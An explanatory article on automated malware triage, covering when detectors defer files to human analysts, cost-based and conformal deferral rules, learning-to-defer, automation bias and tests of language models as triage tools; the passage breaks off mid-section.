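# Human analysts in automated malware triage: workload, deferral rates and trust in machine verdicts

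## What automated malware triage is and where people enter it

Malware is software written to do harm, such as encrypting a victim's documents for ransom, stealing data or giving a stranger control of a machine. Automated malware triage is the first quick sorting of files that might be malware. Software examines each submitted file, called a *sample*, and returns a *verdict* of benign, malicious or uncertain. The pipeline then clears the sample, flags it as malicious or hands it to a person to decide. Handing it over is called *deferral*, and the samples waiting for that person form the *review queue*.

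Antivirus companies automate triage because they receive so many files. *How does Avast detect new malware?* (Salmi, 2016) reports that Avast was receiving between 600,000 and one million files a day a decade ago, nearly half of them unknown. *On the frontline*, an undated description of the antivirus company Doctor Web's laboratory, gives a similar figure of up to a million samples a day. Software processes 93% to 95% of them and analysts handle the rest, which would be 50,000 to 70,000 files on a full day. No laboratory could take that many programs apart by hand, so most of the "manual" work there is presumably quick, and Doctor Web mentions that software helps the analysts with it.

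### The path of one file

On 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded FlashUtil.exe from a malicious website, believing it was a Flash player update. The file was new ransomware, soon known as Bad Rabbit. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) traces the file through Windows Defender Antivirus almost minute by minute. The case is old, but Microsoft's product documentation describes much the same stages.

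An antivirus program usually starts by computing a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looking it up in a database of known files. If the file is new, the program searches it for signatures, which are patterns typical of known malware families, and may briefly emulate it, running it inside an imitation of a computer. *Learning Framework For Detection of Novel Malware* (Lisý, Bošanský and colleagues, 2021) describes this order of checks at Avast, where only a small portion of files gets past them. Malware authors try hard to get past these checks, and they can change a program's bytes, and so its hash, without changing what it does (Ucci, Aniello and Baldoni, 2017, *Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Malware Analysis*).

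After FlashUtil.exe got past the local checks, trained classifiers in Microsoft's cloud assessed it. A classifier is a model fitted to files already known to be malicious or harmless. It typically gives a new file a probability of being malware, which analysts can use to decide whether the file needs a closer look. The first classifiers used only metadata, such as the file's size, signer and origin. They rated the file suspicious, but not enough to block it, so the product locked the file and uploaded it. Within seconds, a neural network that examined the file itself put the probability of malware at 81.6%. Microsoft had set the default blocking threshold at 90% to avoid blocking legitimate programs, so the ransomware was allowed to run.

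Meanwhile the service was running its own copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records what a program does to files, settings and network connections. A second network reached 90.7% with those records added. Fourteen minutes after the first download, when nine customers had already lost their files, the service blocked the file on a tenth customer's machine.

The two classifiers relied on the field's two basic methods. *Static analysis* examines a file's contents without running it, while *dynamic analysis* runs the file and observes its behaviour. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither is enough alone. Packing, which wraps a program in a compressed or encrypted shell, can hide the code from static analysis. Dynamic analysis needs more resources and a sandbox, a safe place to run the sample, and some malware detects the sandbox or stalls until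 the run is over.

Microsoft's service could block FlashUtil.exe without anyone at the company looking at it, but some files stay undecided even after all these stages. Avast's CyberCapture service, which receives tens of thousands of unfamiliar suspicious programs a day, left 24% of them without a conclusive verdict after several hours, until Lisý and colleagues added a new classifier and the share fell to 6%. The system re-analysed undecided files later as its other classifiers adapted, so these shares aren't quite deferral rates. When a file remains undecided, a person may step in. Salmi reports that Avast's analysts examine some unknown files and make the final decision. According to Avast's help page, the customer normally waits a few hours for the answer while the software keeps the file locked.

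### Three places where people review

The first is the antivirus laboratory, where reverse engineers work out what a program does from its machine code. The best description of how such people work is *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 21 professional malware analysts at 18 companies, not all of them antivirus firms. One participant described the usual escalation. Analysts first run the sample in a virtual machine. If it does nothing interesting, they run it on a physical machine, in case it has detected the virtual one. If that fails too, they reverse-engineer it. Most participants analysed between 5 and 20 samples a week, far fewer than Doctor Web's tens of thousands a day, partly because their work had a different purpose. Only one participant worked mainly on blocking malicious files. The others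 extracted a sample's behaviour, sorted malware into families, wrote reports or tracked attackers' methods, all of which takes longer than deciding whether a file is malicious.

In a *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, the analyst may never open the file. A detector has already given its verdict, and the analyst receives a record of the detection as an alert, in a stream with the alerts from every other security tool. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats that raised no alert. Tier 1 analysts decide whether an alert needs investigation, and usually it doesn't.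 In one large SOC that the survey cites, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

The third place is the desk that handles disputed verdicts. Some harmless programs use techniques typical of malware, and some new ones happen to resemble it, so antivirus software sometimes blocks a program that its user knows to be fine. Avast's *Machine Learning For Contested Antivirus Decisions* describes what happens when the user objects:

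1. The user reports the file through a dialog in the product, and the report joins a queue.
2. A specialised pipeline re-analyses the file with a large set of tools, including a sandbox. It can go deeper than the original scan because it can take longer.
3. A decision function combines the tools' outputs into one verdict.
4. If the evidence is inconclusive, the file goes into a manual queue for an analyst.

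The decision function began as a weighted majority vote. Avast's staff then added rules for special cases until there were too many to maintain by hand, and replaced them with a model trained on the pipeline's past files and verdicts. When the model went live on 7 July 2021, the share of disputes that went to analysts fell from 62% to 26%.

That is a large saving in labour, but it measures throughput, and Avast published no error rate alongside it. A model trained on past verdicts can learn the mistakes in them. The 26% is also a share of disputes, which involve a small and unusually difficult selection of files, so it doesn't show how much of a laboratory's whole intake needs a person.

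Microsoft runs a similar desk, which also accepts files that a customer suspects but the software missed. Its systems scan each submission immediately, before an analyst picks it up, and the case closes when an analyst gives a final determination. Files that could affect many computers and submissions from paying enterprise customers go to the front of the queue.

### Counting the errors

People judge such a pipeline by measures that all come from one table of counts. This example uses invented numbers for a day when 10,000 samples arrive and 200 of them are malicious.

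| | Flagged as malicious | Deferred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 150 | 30 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign | 49 | 245 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| All samples | 199 | 275 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of incoming cases that are malicious, is 2%. The *deferral rate* is 275 out of 10,000, or 2.75%. The 20 malicious files the detector cleared are *false negatives*, or misses. The 49 benign files it flagged are *false positives*, or false alarms.

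*Recall* is the share of malicious files caught. It is 75% if only flags count and 90% if deferrals count too. The higher figure assumes that the analyst judges all 30 deferred malicious files correctly. *Specificity* is the share of benign files that the detector did not flag, 99.5%. If deferrals count as errors, it is the share that the detector cleared, 97%. *Precision* is the share of flagged files that are malicious, 150 out of 199, or about 75%. In the analyst's review queue, only 30 out of 275 files are malicious, or about 11%.

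A malware detector can have high precision but poor recall. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges and Oesch (2020) tested four commercial detectors on 3,536 files. All four had near-perfect precision, but 37% of the malware went undetected. The precision may also be inflated, because 72% of the test files were malicious, which left few benign files that could trigger false alarms.

The base rate has an even stronger effect on the queue. Suppose the invented detector behaved as before, but half of the 10,000 samples were malicious. It would defer 750 malicious files and 125 benign ones, so the analyst would find malware in six of every seven deferred files. Sava and colleagues tested language models as triage tools on an even mix like this, and they warn that real intake is mostly benign and that the queue's precision depends on the mix. Readers of a test result should therefore check its base rate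 first.

The errors also have different consequences. Nobody is due to look again at a malicious file that the pipeline has cleared, whereas an analyst can still clear a benign file that it has deferred, though this takes some time. Sava and colleagues give this difference as their reason for allowing an "uncertain" verdict instead of forcing every sample into benign or malicious. Flagging a benign file as malicious falls in between. It may stop someone's work, but that person has a reason to complain and somewhere to do so, while a missed malicious file often prompts no complaint until it has done damage.

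Deferral makes customers wait, and each benign file in the queue delays the malicious ones behind it. An operator can estimate how harmful each outcome would be and set the thresholds accordingly. Microsoft notes that in the Bad Rabbit case, a customer willing to accept more false positives could have chosen a more aggressive setting, and the 81.6% score might then have been enough to protect the first victim.

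### When a person follows the machine

Deferral has a fairly exact meaning in the research literature. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector", which determines whether the classifier or the human expert should answer. This arrangement is a rule for routing cases and, as the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) points out, defines no interaction between the classifier and the expert.

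Analysts often judge the samples routed to them with the machine's score or verdict on the screen. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people discount information that contradicts the output, and that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as confirming a malicious verdict on a harmless installer. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

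The opposite failure is *under-reliance*, which means rejecting correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An *override* is any final decision by an analyst that differs from the machine's verdict, whether good or bad.

The rate at which analysts agree with the machine reveals very little about whether they override the right verdicts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this point about studies that measure only agreement. Suppose a detector labels 100 files as benign or malicious and gets 5 wrong. One analyst overrides exactly those 5 and ends with every case right. Another overrides 5 correct verdicts, accepts the 5 wrong ones and ends with 90 right. Both agreed with the machine 95% of the time, so telling them apart requires knowing the true answers.

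### Files, alerts and emails

Many studies of detectors use malware files, but most controlled experiments on whether people follow a machine's verdict use phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into giving up a password or opening something harmful) or network alerts. Sava and colleagues, whose system produces a verdict and a written report on each file, say that finding out whether the reports improve analysts' decisions "would require a human study".

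A few studies have people examine files. In *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM* (2024), analysts used a language model's explanations while examining malware and then gave interviews. Some found it difficult to rely on the model's output alone, and some complained that its explanations forced a connection between unrelated details and malware. This feedback is useful to designers, but interviews can't show how often people accept a wrong verdict.

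Much of what applies to reviewing emails and alerts probably applies to malware triage too. In all three settings, real threats are rare, the reviewer is short of time, and a machine's verdict is already on the screen. But checking a program may take more effort. A person can read a whole email, while the programs in the test by Sava and colleagues had about 1,200 functions on average, and nearly a third of the programs came wrapped in a packer, protector or installer. If the analysts interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues handled 5 to 20 samples in a forty-hour week and did nothing else, they would have had two to eight hours for each.

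Malware analysts may rely on machine verdicts more or less than participants in email experiments do. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the machine's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. Verdicts on packed programs are hard to check, so malware analysts might rely on the machine more than the email experiments suggest. But a reverse engineer can run the file and collect new evidence, which someone reading a suspicious email usually can't do. Until someone runs the experiment on files, a percentage from an email study is a good reason for a team to test its own analysts, but a poor basis for staffing plans.

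## Deciding which files go to a person

The pipeline needs a rule that uses the detector's probability that a file is malware to decide whether to clear, flag or defer it. Researchers who study such rules often call deferral "rejection", because the classifier rejects the case instead of classifying it.

### Comparing the costs

Most of this work goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the aim as minimising expected loss. Suppose every error carries a loss of C and every rejection a loss of R. If the most likely answer has probability m, giving that answer has an expected loss of (1 − m) × C. The system should reject the case when this is more than R, which happens when m is below 1 − R/C.

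Chow's rule in this form treats all errors alike, but missing malware usually costs more than blocking a harmless program. Let p be the probability that a file is malicious, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of one review. Then, on average:

- clearing the file costs p × M
- flagging it costs (1 − p) × F
- deferring it costs R, if the reviewer is always right.

Deferral is the cheapest action when R is smaller than both of the other costs, which gives a band of probabilities:

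R/M < p < 1 − R/F

Suppose a missed malicious file counts as a loss of 1,000, a false alarm as 100 and a human review as 5. If reviewers make no mistakes, sending a file to a person gives the lowest expected loss when the probability that the file is malicious is between 0.005 and 0.95. Reviewer mistakes narrow that range.

| Probability of malware | Clear | Flag | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
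| 0.001 | 1 | 99.9 | 5 | Clear |
| 0.05 | 50 | 95 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.816 | 816 | 18.4 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.97 | 970 | 3 | 5 | Flag |

The fourth row uses the score that Microsoft's neural network gave the Bad Rabbit file before the service let it run. With these invented costs, letting the file run had the highest expected cost of the three actions. If no reviewer is available, the detector should flag any file with p above F/(M + F), or about 0.09. Assuming the scores were accurate probabilities, Microsoft's blocking threshold of 0.9 would minimize expected cost only if a false alarm cost nine times as much as a miss.

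The lower edge of the band is very strict. If 2% of incoming files are malicious, a file the detector has no evidence about has a p of 0.02, and the rule defers it. The detector can clear a file only if the evidence cuts the odds of malware to about a quarter of the base rate. With these costs, a weak detector would therefore defer nearly everything.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

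The rule compares probabilities with ratios of costs, so the probabilities have to be *calibrated*. If they are, about 10% of the files scored 0.1 are malicious. A detector can rank files well without being calibrated. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on an even mix of malicious and benign files and then deploys it where 2% are malicious. A file scored 0.95 now has only about a 28% chance of being malware. The ranking hasn't changed, but the rule will start flagging files that it should send to an analyst.

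Overconfidence about new malware is more dangerous. Suppose a new family resembles ordinary installers and the detector scores its files at 0.001, but 3% of the files that look like this are malicious. Under the rule, the expected cost of clearing one is 1. The actual average cost is 30, six times the cost of a review, but no file in the group reaches an analyst. Errors within the band of scores sent to analysts do much less harm, because a file scored 0.3 that should have scored 0.6 is reviewed either way.

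*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) confirms that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) found in a simulation that displaying confidence that didn't match the costs of the decision significantly increased false negatives.

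Calibration normally requires a recent set of files with known labels, with malicious and benign files in roughly the same proportions as in real intake. It is hardest at the lower edge of the band, where malicious files are scarce. Among 1,000 files with a true probability of 0.005 of being malicious, a team should expect only five malicious ones.

Even a well-calibrated detector can lose its calibration as malware changes. In *Prescience*, Deo, Dash and colleagues (2016) tried to detect this using about 90,000 samples arranged by date. They used Venn-Abers predictors, which calibrate each score twice, once as if the new file were benign and once as if it were malicious. A wide gap between the two resulting probabilities indicates uncertainty. The method could identify when detectors were becoming obsolete, but a team would still need newly labelled files to update them.

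### Deferring a fixed share

In selective classification, the operator starts from a workload instead of a price and fixes the *coverage*, the share of files that the detector must classify by itself. The detector defers the files with the lowest confidence scores. If a team can review 300 of 10,000 files a day, the coverage is 97%. To set the threshold, the operator scores a recent batch of files and finds the confidence level that 3% of them fall below.

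This step requires only a sensible ordering of the files, not labels or calibrated probabilities. The operator still needs labels to find out how many of the other 97% the detector gets wrong. A fixed share doesn't change with the contents of the day's files, so analysts may review files on a quiet day that the cost rule would have cleared, and during an outbreak the detector may have to decide on files that analysts should have seen.

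Reviewing the "least sure" files first is also the wrong order when errors have unequal costs. "Least sure" usually means closest to 0.5, but in the worked example a review saves the most at about 0.09, where clearing and flagging both cost about 91. Files at 0.05 and 0.5 should have equal priority, because the best automatic action costs 50 for each. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives a general version of the better ordering, which ranks cases by how far the machine's expected loss exceeds the human's and defers as many from the top as the budget allows.

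Ranking by cost has the same effect as raising the cost of a review until the band fits the available time. Raising it from 5 to 20, for example, narrows the band to between 0.02 and 0.80. This is reasonable when the queue is busy, because each review then delays other cases as well as taking the analyst's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models backed by a limited number of experts, likewise lets the cost of deferral depend on the state of the queue.

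In *EGAMA-RC*, Nti (2026) combines confidence with disagreement between several malware classifiers and a measure of how unusual the sample is. The system then accepts the verdict, escalates the sample to stronger analysis, sends it to an analyst or flags it as possibly belonging to a new family. The novelty check matters because several models trained on the same old malware can all be confidently wrong about something new.

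### Rejecting files that fit their class poorly

A classifier's probabilities for "benign" and "malicious" must add up to one, even for a file that resembles neither class. Conformal evaluation measures the fit to each class separately, so both can be poor. Its best-known use in malware detection is a system called Transcend, which Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) revised in *Transcending Transcend*. It works as follows:

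1. The developer chooses a measure of how badly a file fits a class. For a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, this can be the share of trees that disagree with the verdict.
2. The software computes this measure for a calibration set of files with known labels.
3. The classifier gives its verdict on a new file. The software then finds the share of calibration files in that class that fit as badly or worse, which is the file's *credibility*. If the verdict is benign and 12 of 1,000 known benign files fit that badly, the credibility is 0.012.
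4. If the credibility is below the threshold for that class, the system defers the file.

A credibility of 0.012 means that the file would be an unusual member of the class the classifier chose, not that it is 98.8% likely to be malware. Barbero and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that deferred less than 15% of the calibration files and gave the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on the files the system kept.

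The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on Barbero and colleagues' data. They reduced this to 11.5 hours by setting aside one calibration set. A more robust variant splits the data into ten parts, calibrates on each in turn and decides whether to keep a verdict by a vote of the ten resulting models. An operator can change the number of votes required without retraining.

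The system was trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, about 259,000 apps in all. Without deferral, the detector became worse than random in less than a year, and its F1 averaged about 0.48 over the four years. The average was 0.95 on the files that the voting variant kept. Thresholds on the classifier's raw probabilities raised the average to only 0.53, and many of the files they rejected would have received correct verdicts.

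This is good evidence that a system can withhold many of its wrong verdicts as malware changes. But F1 leaves out benign files that the detector would have cleared correctly, so it doesn't show how many reviews were unnecessary. The reason raw probabilities did so badly is also unclear. The detector was a linear classifier, which normally derives its probability from a file's distance to the boundary between the classes. That distance can also serve as the measure of fit, so with well-chosen thresholds the two methods might have deferred similar files. In a test on PDF files, where the malware changed less, thresholds on probabilities worked much better.

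Conformal evaluation can fail in several ways. If it measures fit by distance from the boundary, a strange file that lands deep on the benign side scores as an excellent fit, and the system clears it. Conformal evaluation can also fail if the calibration set doesn't represent the incoming files. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a detector that compares each app with a small buffer of earlier ones, and it rejected more correct verdicts than it kept. They suspect the buffer was too small. The 15% limit applies only during calibration, so the queue can grow well beyond it as malware changes.

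*Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026) describes another conformal method, which limits errors directly. It closes low-scoring SOC alerts, escalates high-scoring ones and defers those in between. If the operator allows it to close at most 1% of real threats, the standard calculation requires at least 99 known threats for calibration. With fewer, the system shouldn't close anything automatically. The limit holds only on average, and only while new alerts resemble the calibration data. When the researchers applied their classifiers to a different dataset and recalibrated them there, the worst-affected ones deferred most alerts.

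### Learning where people do better

All these rules except the ranking by difference in loss defer files because the detector is unsure, whether or not an analyst would do better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) makes this objection to deferral based on confidence alone. Deferral costs money and adds errors if the detector is right about 70% of the time on some kind of packed installer and analysts are right 60% of the time. But it makes sense if analysts recognise nearly all of a company's own administrative tools and the detector is right on 90% of them, even though the detector is fairly confident.

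*Learning to defer* trains the router on this comparison. In the notation of Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, the classifier m gives a verdict from the file's features X, and the analyst h gives one from information Z, which may include things the classifier never receives. The rejector r is 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when the analyst does. If Y is the truth, training tries to minimise the error of the whole system:

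P(r(X) = 0 and m(X) ≠ Y) + P(r(X) = 1 and h(Z) ≠ Y)

The simplest way to decide which files go to an analyst is to train the classifier first, then train a second model to predict when the analyst will be wrong. The system defers a file if the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the analyst. Joint training does not penalise the classifier for mistakes on files that the analyst will decide, so the classifier can specialise in the rest.

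Either way, the training data must include both an analyst's verdict and the true answer for each file. If a malware team's only label is the analyst's verdict, the router would learn that analysts are never wrong. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of X-rays, where the true label could come from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the human prediction from another radiologist. A malware team could similarly have several analysts examine a set of old files. That set should include files that the detector once cleared, because ordinary review records contain verdicts only on deferred files.

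Training can also fail to find a good classifier and rejector when one exists. Mozannar and colleagues constructed a problem that a simple pair could together solve without errors, and all the earlier methods they tested failed on it. They proved that finding a good pair is computationally hard in general, and offered an exact method for moderately sized problems and a faster approximation for larger ones.

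Joint training also leaves the classifier weakest on the files it learns to hand over, which is a problem if the analysts are away and it has to classify those files itself. Analysts' accuracy also changes over time. To account for this, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the router a history of each expert's recent results, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as a function of accumulated workload.

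### Trying a costlier model first

The "expert" that receives a deferred file can be another program. Nguyen, Zak and colleagues, in *Minimizing Compute Costs*, tested this on Windows malware. Their cheap model reads a file's raw bytes in about 0.02 seconds, while running the file in a sandbox takes 526 seconds on average. They compared two rules:

- *Reject* runs the sandbox whenever the cheap model's uncertainty is above a threshold.
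- *Defer* also requires the cheap model to predict that the sandbox model will be right. To make this possible, the researchers trained the cheap model on the sandbox model's past successes and failures as well as on malware labels.

The reject rule sent 13.2% of the test files to the sandbox and was about as accurate as averaging both models' verdicts on every file. The defer rule sent 17.3% and was more accurate than averaging. The defer rule has an extra condition, but it could still send more files because the researchers tuned each rule's threshold separately. For 10,000 files, running 17.3% in the sandbox would take about 10.5 days, compared with 61 days for all of them.

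Using the sandbox selectively helped because when malware stays inactive during the run, the sandbox model has little evidence to judge. The files were half malicious and half benign, so the same thresholds could select a very different share of the files that arrive in practice.

Human review is expensive enough that even a modest sandbox can reduce the total cost. Suppose a sandbox run costs 0.1 and a review still costs 5. The detector gives a group of files a p of 0.02, so the cost rule would send them all to an analyst. If the sandbox lowers p to 0.001 for 80% of them and raises it to about 0.1 for the rest, the analyst reviews only the other 20%. The average cost per file falls from 5 to 1.9, including the cost of the few misses among the cleared files.

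### Limits on each analyst's caseload

Basic learning to defer assigns each file separately, so if one analyst is better than the detector and every other analyst on every file, that analyst gets the entire queue. A team can add an overall workload limit during training, but analysts take days off and work different shifts, so the limits need to be adjustable after training.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) use a classifier to estimate the probability of fraud, a separate model to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, and a solver to assign a whole batch of cases at once without exceeding anyone's workload limit. They weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. Each past case needs a verdict from only one analyst, which is much closer to what a real team has on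 file, but it still needs a true label.

Assigning a batch of files together, rather than one at a time, can make triage much more accurate. Suppose analyst A has a 0.95 probability of being right on one file and 0.90 on a second, analyst B has 0.94 and 0.60, and each has time for only one file. A rule that takes the files in order gives the first to A and the second to B, for an expected 1.55 correct verdicts. Swapping them raises this to 1.84.

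Alves and colleagues tested the system on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated analysts, so the evidence doesn't come from malware or real reviewers. In one typical setting, the weighted error total, counting each miss as 1, was 4.58 per 100 alerts when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with their method. These figures exclude the analysts' time, although they handled about 90% of the alerts.

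In the settings where false alarms were penalized least, the model of the analysts couldn't reliably predict which of them would be right, and in one of these settings the method did no better than random assignment. Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate would then look worse than their colleagues'. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide fresh training data.

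### Learning from analysts' corrections to SOC alerts

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to network alerts. Its system, L2DHF, assigns each alert one of five priorities from normal to critical, so an error is a wrong priority. A group of classifiers proposes the priority. If an analyst has already judged a matching alert, the system reuses that answer. Otherwise a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and reward, accepts the proposed priority or defers the alert to an analyst.

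The agent earns 9 points for deferring a critical alert with the wrong priority, fewer for less serious alerts, and 1 point if the alert is normal. It loses 5 points for deferring an alert whose priority was already right and gets 0 for not deferring. Ignoring future rewards, deferring a possible critical alert has a positive expected reward only when the chance of a wrong priority is above 5/14, or about 36%. A team unwilling to accept a 20% chance of overlooking a critical alert would need different rewards.

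The test simulated 12 weeks with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes an hour for reviews. The dataset's own labels supplied the analyst's answers, so the simulated analyst never made a mistake. Ndichu and colleagues object to this simulated feedback and to the study's nonstandard measure of accuracy. In a real SOC, a wrong answer would stay in the store of past judgements and decide every later alert that matched.

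On one dataset, UNSW-NB15, accuracy on critical alerts rose from 84% for the classifiers alone to 98%, and deferrals fell from 16 to 10 an hour as the agent learned. But nearly nine in ten of the alerts were normal, and the researchers kept these away from the agent because the classifiers had labelled them all correctly, which a real operator couldn't know in advance.

On the other dataset, CICIDS2017, the analyst's time ran out so often that 90% of alerts kept the classifiers' priority. L2DHF gave the right priority to every critical alert it processed, but it processed only 63% of the critical alerts. The classifiers alone had given the right priority to 62%. Since L2DHF sorts alerts by the classifiers' priority before the agent sees them, it may mostly have processed critical alerts that the classifiers had already recognised. According to the researchers' error counts, the classifiers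 labelled every critical alert they got wrong as "normal", which would put those alerts last in line. A team using a similar system should reserve some review time for low-priority alerts.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it defers | What the team must know | When the queue is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | Files for which a review is the cheapest action | Calibrated probabilities and the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review | The team raises the price of a review, which narrows the band |
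| Selective classification | A fixed share of files, least certain first | A reliable ordering by confidence, plus labels to check the error rate | The team raises the coverage, and the detector decides more uncertain files |
| Conformal evaluation | Files that fit their predicted class poorly | Recent labelled files and a suitable measure of fit | The queue keeps growing unless the team lowers the thresholds and accepts worse-fitting files |
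| Learning to defer | Files on which the analyst is more likely to be right | Analysts' verdicts and independent true labels for the same files | The basic version has no limit, though a team can add one in training |
| Learning to defer with caseload limits | The cases where each analyst's limited time helps most | One analyst's verdict and a true label per past case, error costs and current limits | The classifier decides the remaining cases |
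| Costlier model first | Files on which the cheap model is uncertain and, in the stricter version, the costly one is likely to be right | Labelled files with results from both models | The team raises the uncertainty threshold, and the cheap model decides more files |
| L2DHF | Alerts whose priority the agent expects an analyst to change | A steady supply of accurate corrections and suitable rewards | The remaining alerts keep the machine's priority |

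## Deferral rates measured in tests

In recent tests, malware detectors have deferred from less than 1% to more than 40% of files. Every test in this section used files, mostly Windows programs and Android apps, and none involved analysts. The researchers counted how many files a system deferred and checked its verdicts against the dataset's labels. Most of those labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flag it as malicious.

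### Eight language models on the same programs

Deferral rates can differ widely even when every detector judges the same files under the same rules. Sava and colleagues showed this in November 2026 with TRIAGE-CPG, in which a language model reads parts of a Windows program and clears, flags or defers it:

1. A decompiler turns the machine code into something closer to source code and records which functions call which.
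2. A fixed formula ranks the functions, favouring long ones, ones that call many others and ones that use outside code libraries. The model reads the top tenth, but at least 10 functions (if there are that many) and at most 75.
3. The model may read up to 30 more functions of its own choice.
4. The model reviews its notes and gives a verdict of benign, malicious or suspicious. "Suspicious" means deferral.

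The researchers took 1,000 programs from VirusTotal, half of them malicious, and set 600 aside until the design was final. They then ran each of eight models once on those 600. The best-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read about 40 of the roughly 1,000 functions in an average program. The programs weren't arranged by date, so the test can't show how the rates change over time.

A program counted as benign if no antivirus engine detected it and as malicious if at least ten did. The researchers left out every program with one to nine detections, which is a serious gap in a study of deferral. Engines disagree on these files, and analysts probably receive many of them. New malware also often has few detections at first. The models might defer far more often and make more mistakes on such files.

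The counts in this table follow from the rates that Sava and colleagues report for two of the models.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious: flagged / deferred / cleared | 195 / 37 / 68 | 181 / 109 / 10 |
| Benign: flagged / deferred / cleared | 12 / 7 / 281 | 63 / 137 / 100 |
| Deferral rate | 7.3% | 41.0% |
| Malicious share of the queue | 84.1% | 44.3% |
| Strict recall / specificity | 0.650 / 0.960 | 0.603 / 0.790 |
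| Triage recall / specificity | 0.773 / 0.937 | 0.967 / 0.333 |

The *strict* reading counts only flags as malicious verdicts, while the *triage* reading also counts every deferral. DeepSeek V4 Pro cleared only 10 malicious programs, but it also cleared only a third of the benign ones. Malware made up a smaller share of its queue than of the whole test set.

The main score, *triage balanced accuracy*, is the average of recall and specificity in the triage reading:

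½ × (share of malware not cleared + share of benign programs cleared)

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.855 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.650. A model that deferred everything would score only 0.5. But the measure penalises putting a benign program in the queue as heavily as a false alarm, and its fixed weights for misses and unnecessary reviews may not suit a particular team.

With the invented costs from the previous section (1,000 for a miss, 100 for a false alarm and 5 for a review), Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the 600 programs would cost about 69,000 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's about 18,000, even though DeepSeek's score was much lower. This assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If only 2% of files were malicious and the models behaved as before, Gemini would cost about 86,000 per 10,000 files and DeepSeek about 235,000, mostly because DeepSeek flags 21% of benign programs.

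The other models varied in how cautious they were. Gemini 3.5 Flash deferred 12.0% of the programs, and 87.5% of its queue was malicious. GLM 5.2 deferred about 17%, and 60.2% of its queue was malicious. Gemma 4 26B flagged 88% of the malware but also 63% of the benign programs. Neither a model's size nor whether its weights were public explained the differences.

Some of the variation is random. When the researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite three times on a separate set of 200 programs, the runs agreed on 91% of verdicts, and most disagreements involved "suspicious". A deferral rate from a single run is therefore slightly uncertain. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes a detector made of several language-model agents that uses this kind of instability to measure doubt.

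### Packed files and second opinions

TRIAGE-CPG neither unpacks programs nor runs them, so a packer, protector or installer can hide the relevant code. On average across the eight models, 61% of deferred malware came in such a wrapper, compared with 29% of all the malware in the test. Sava and colleagues suggest sending wrapped files to unpacking or dynamic analysis. If that settles many of them, analysts would need to review far fewer files than the deferral rate implies. It wouldn't solve the whole problem, because 44% of the malware that the models cleared also came in a wrapper.

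The deferral rate also depends on how much information the model is given. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified 145 of 200 programs as suspicious and flagged only one when it was given just each program's metadata, such as its headers and the list of outside functions it uses.

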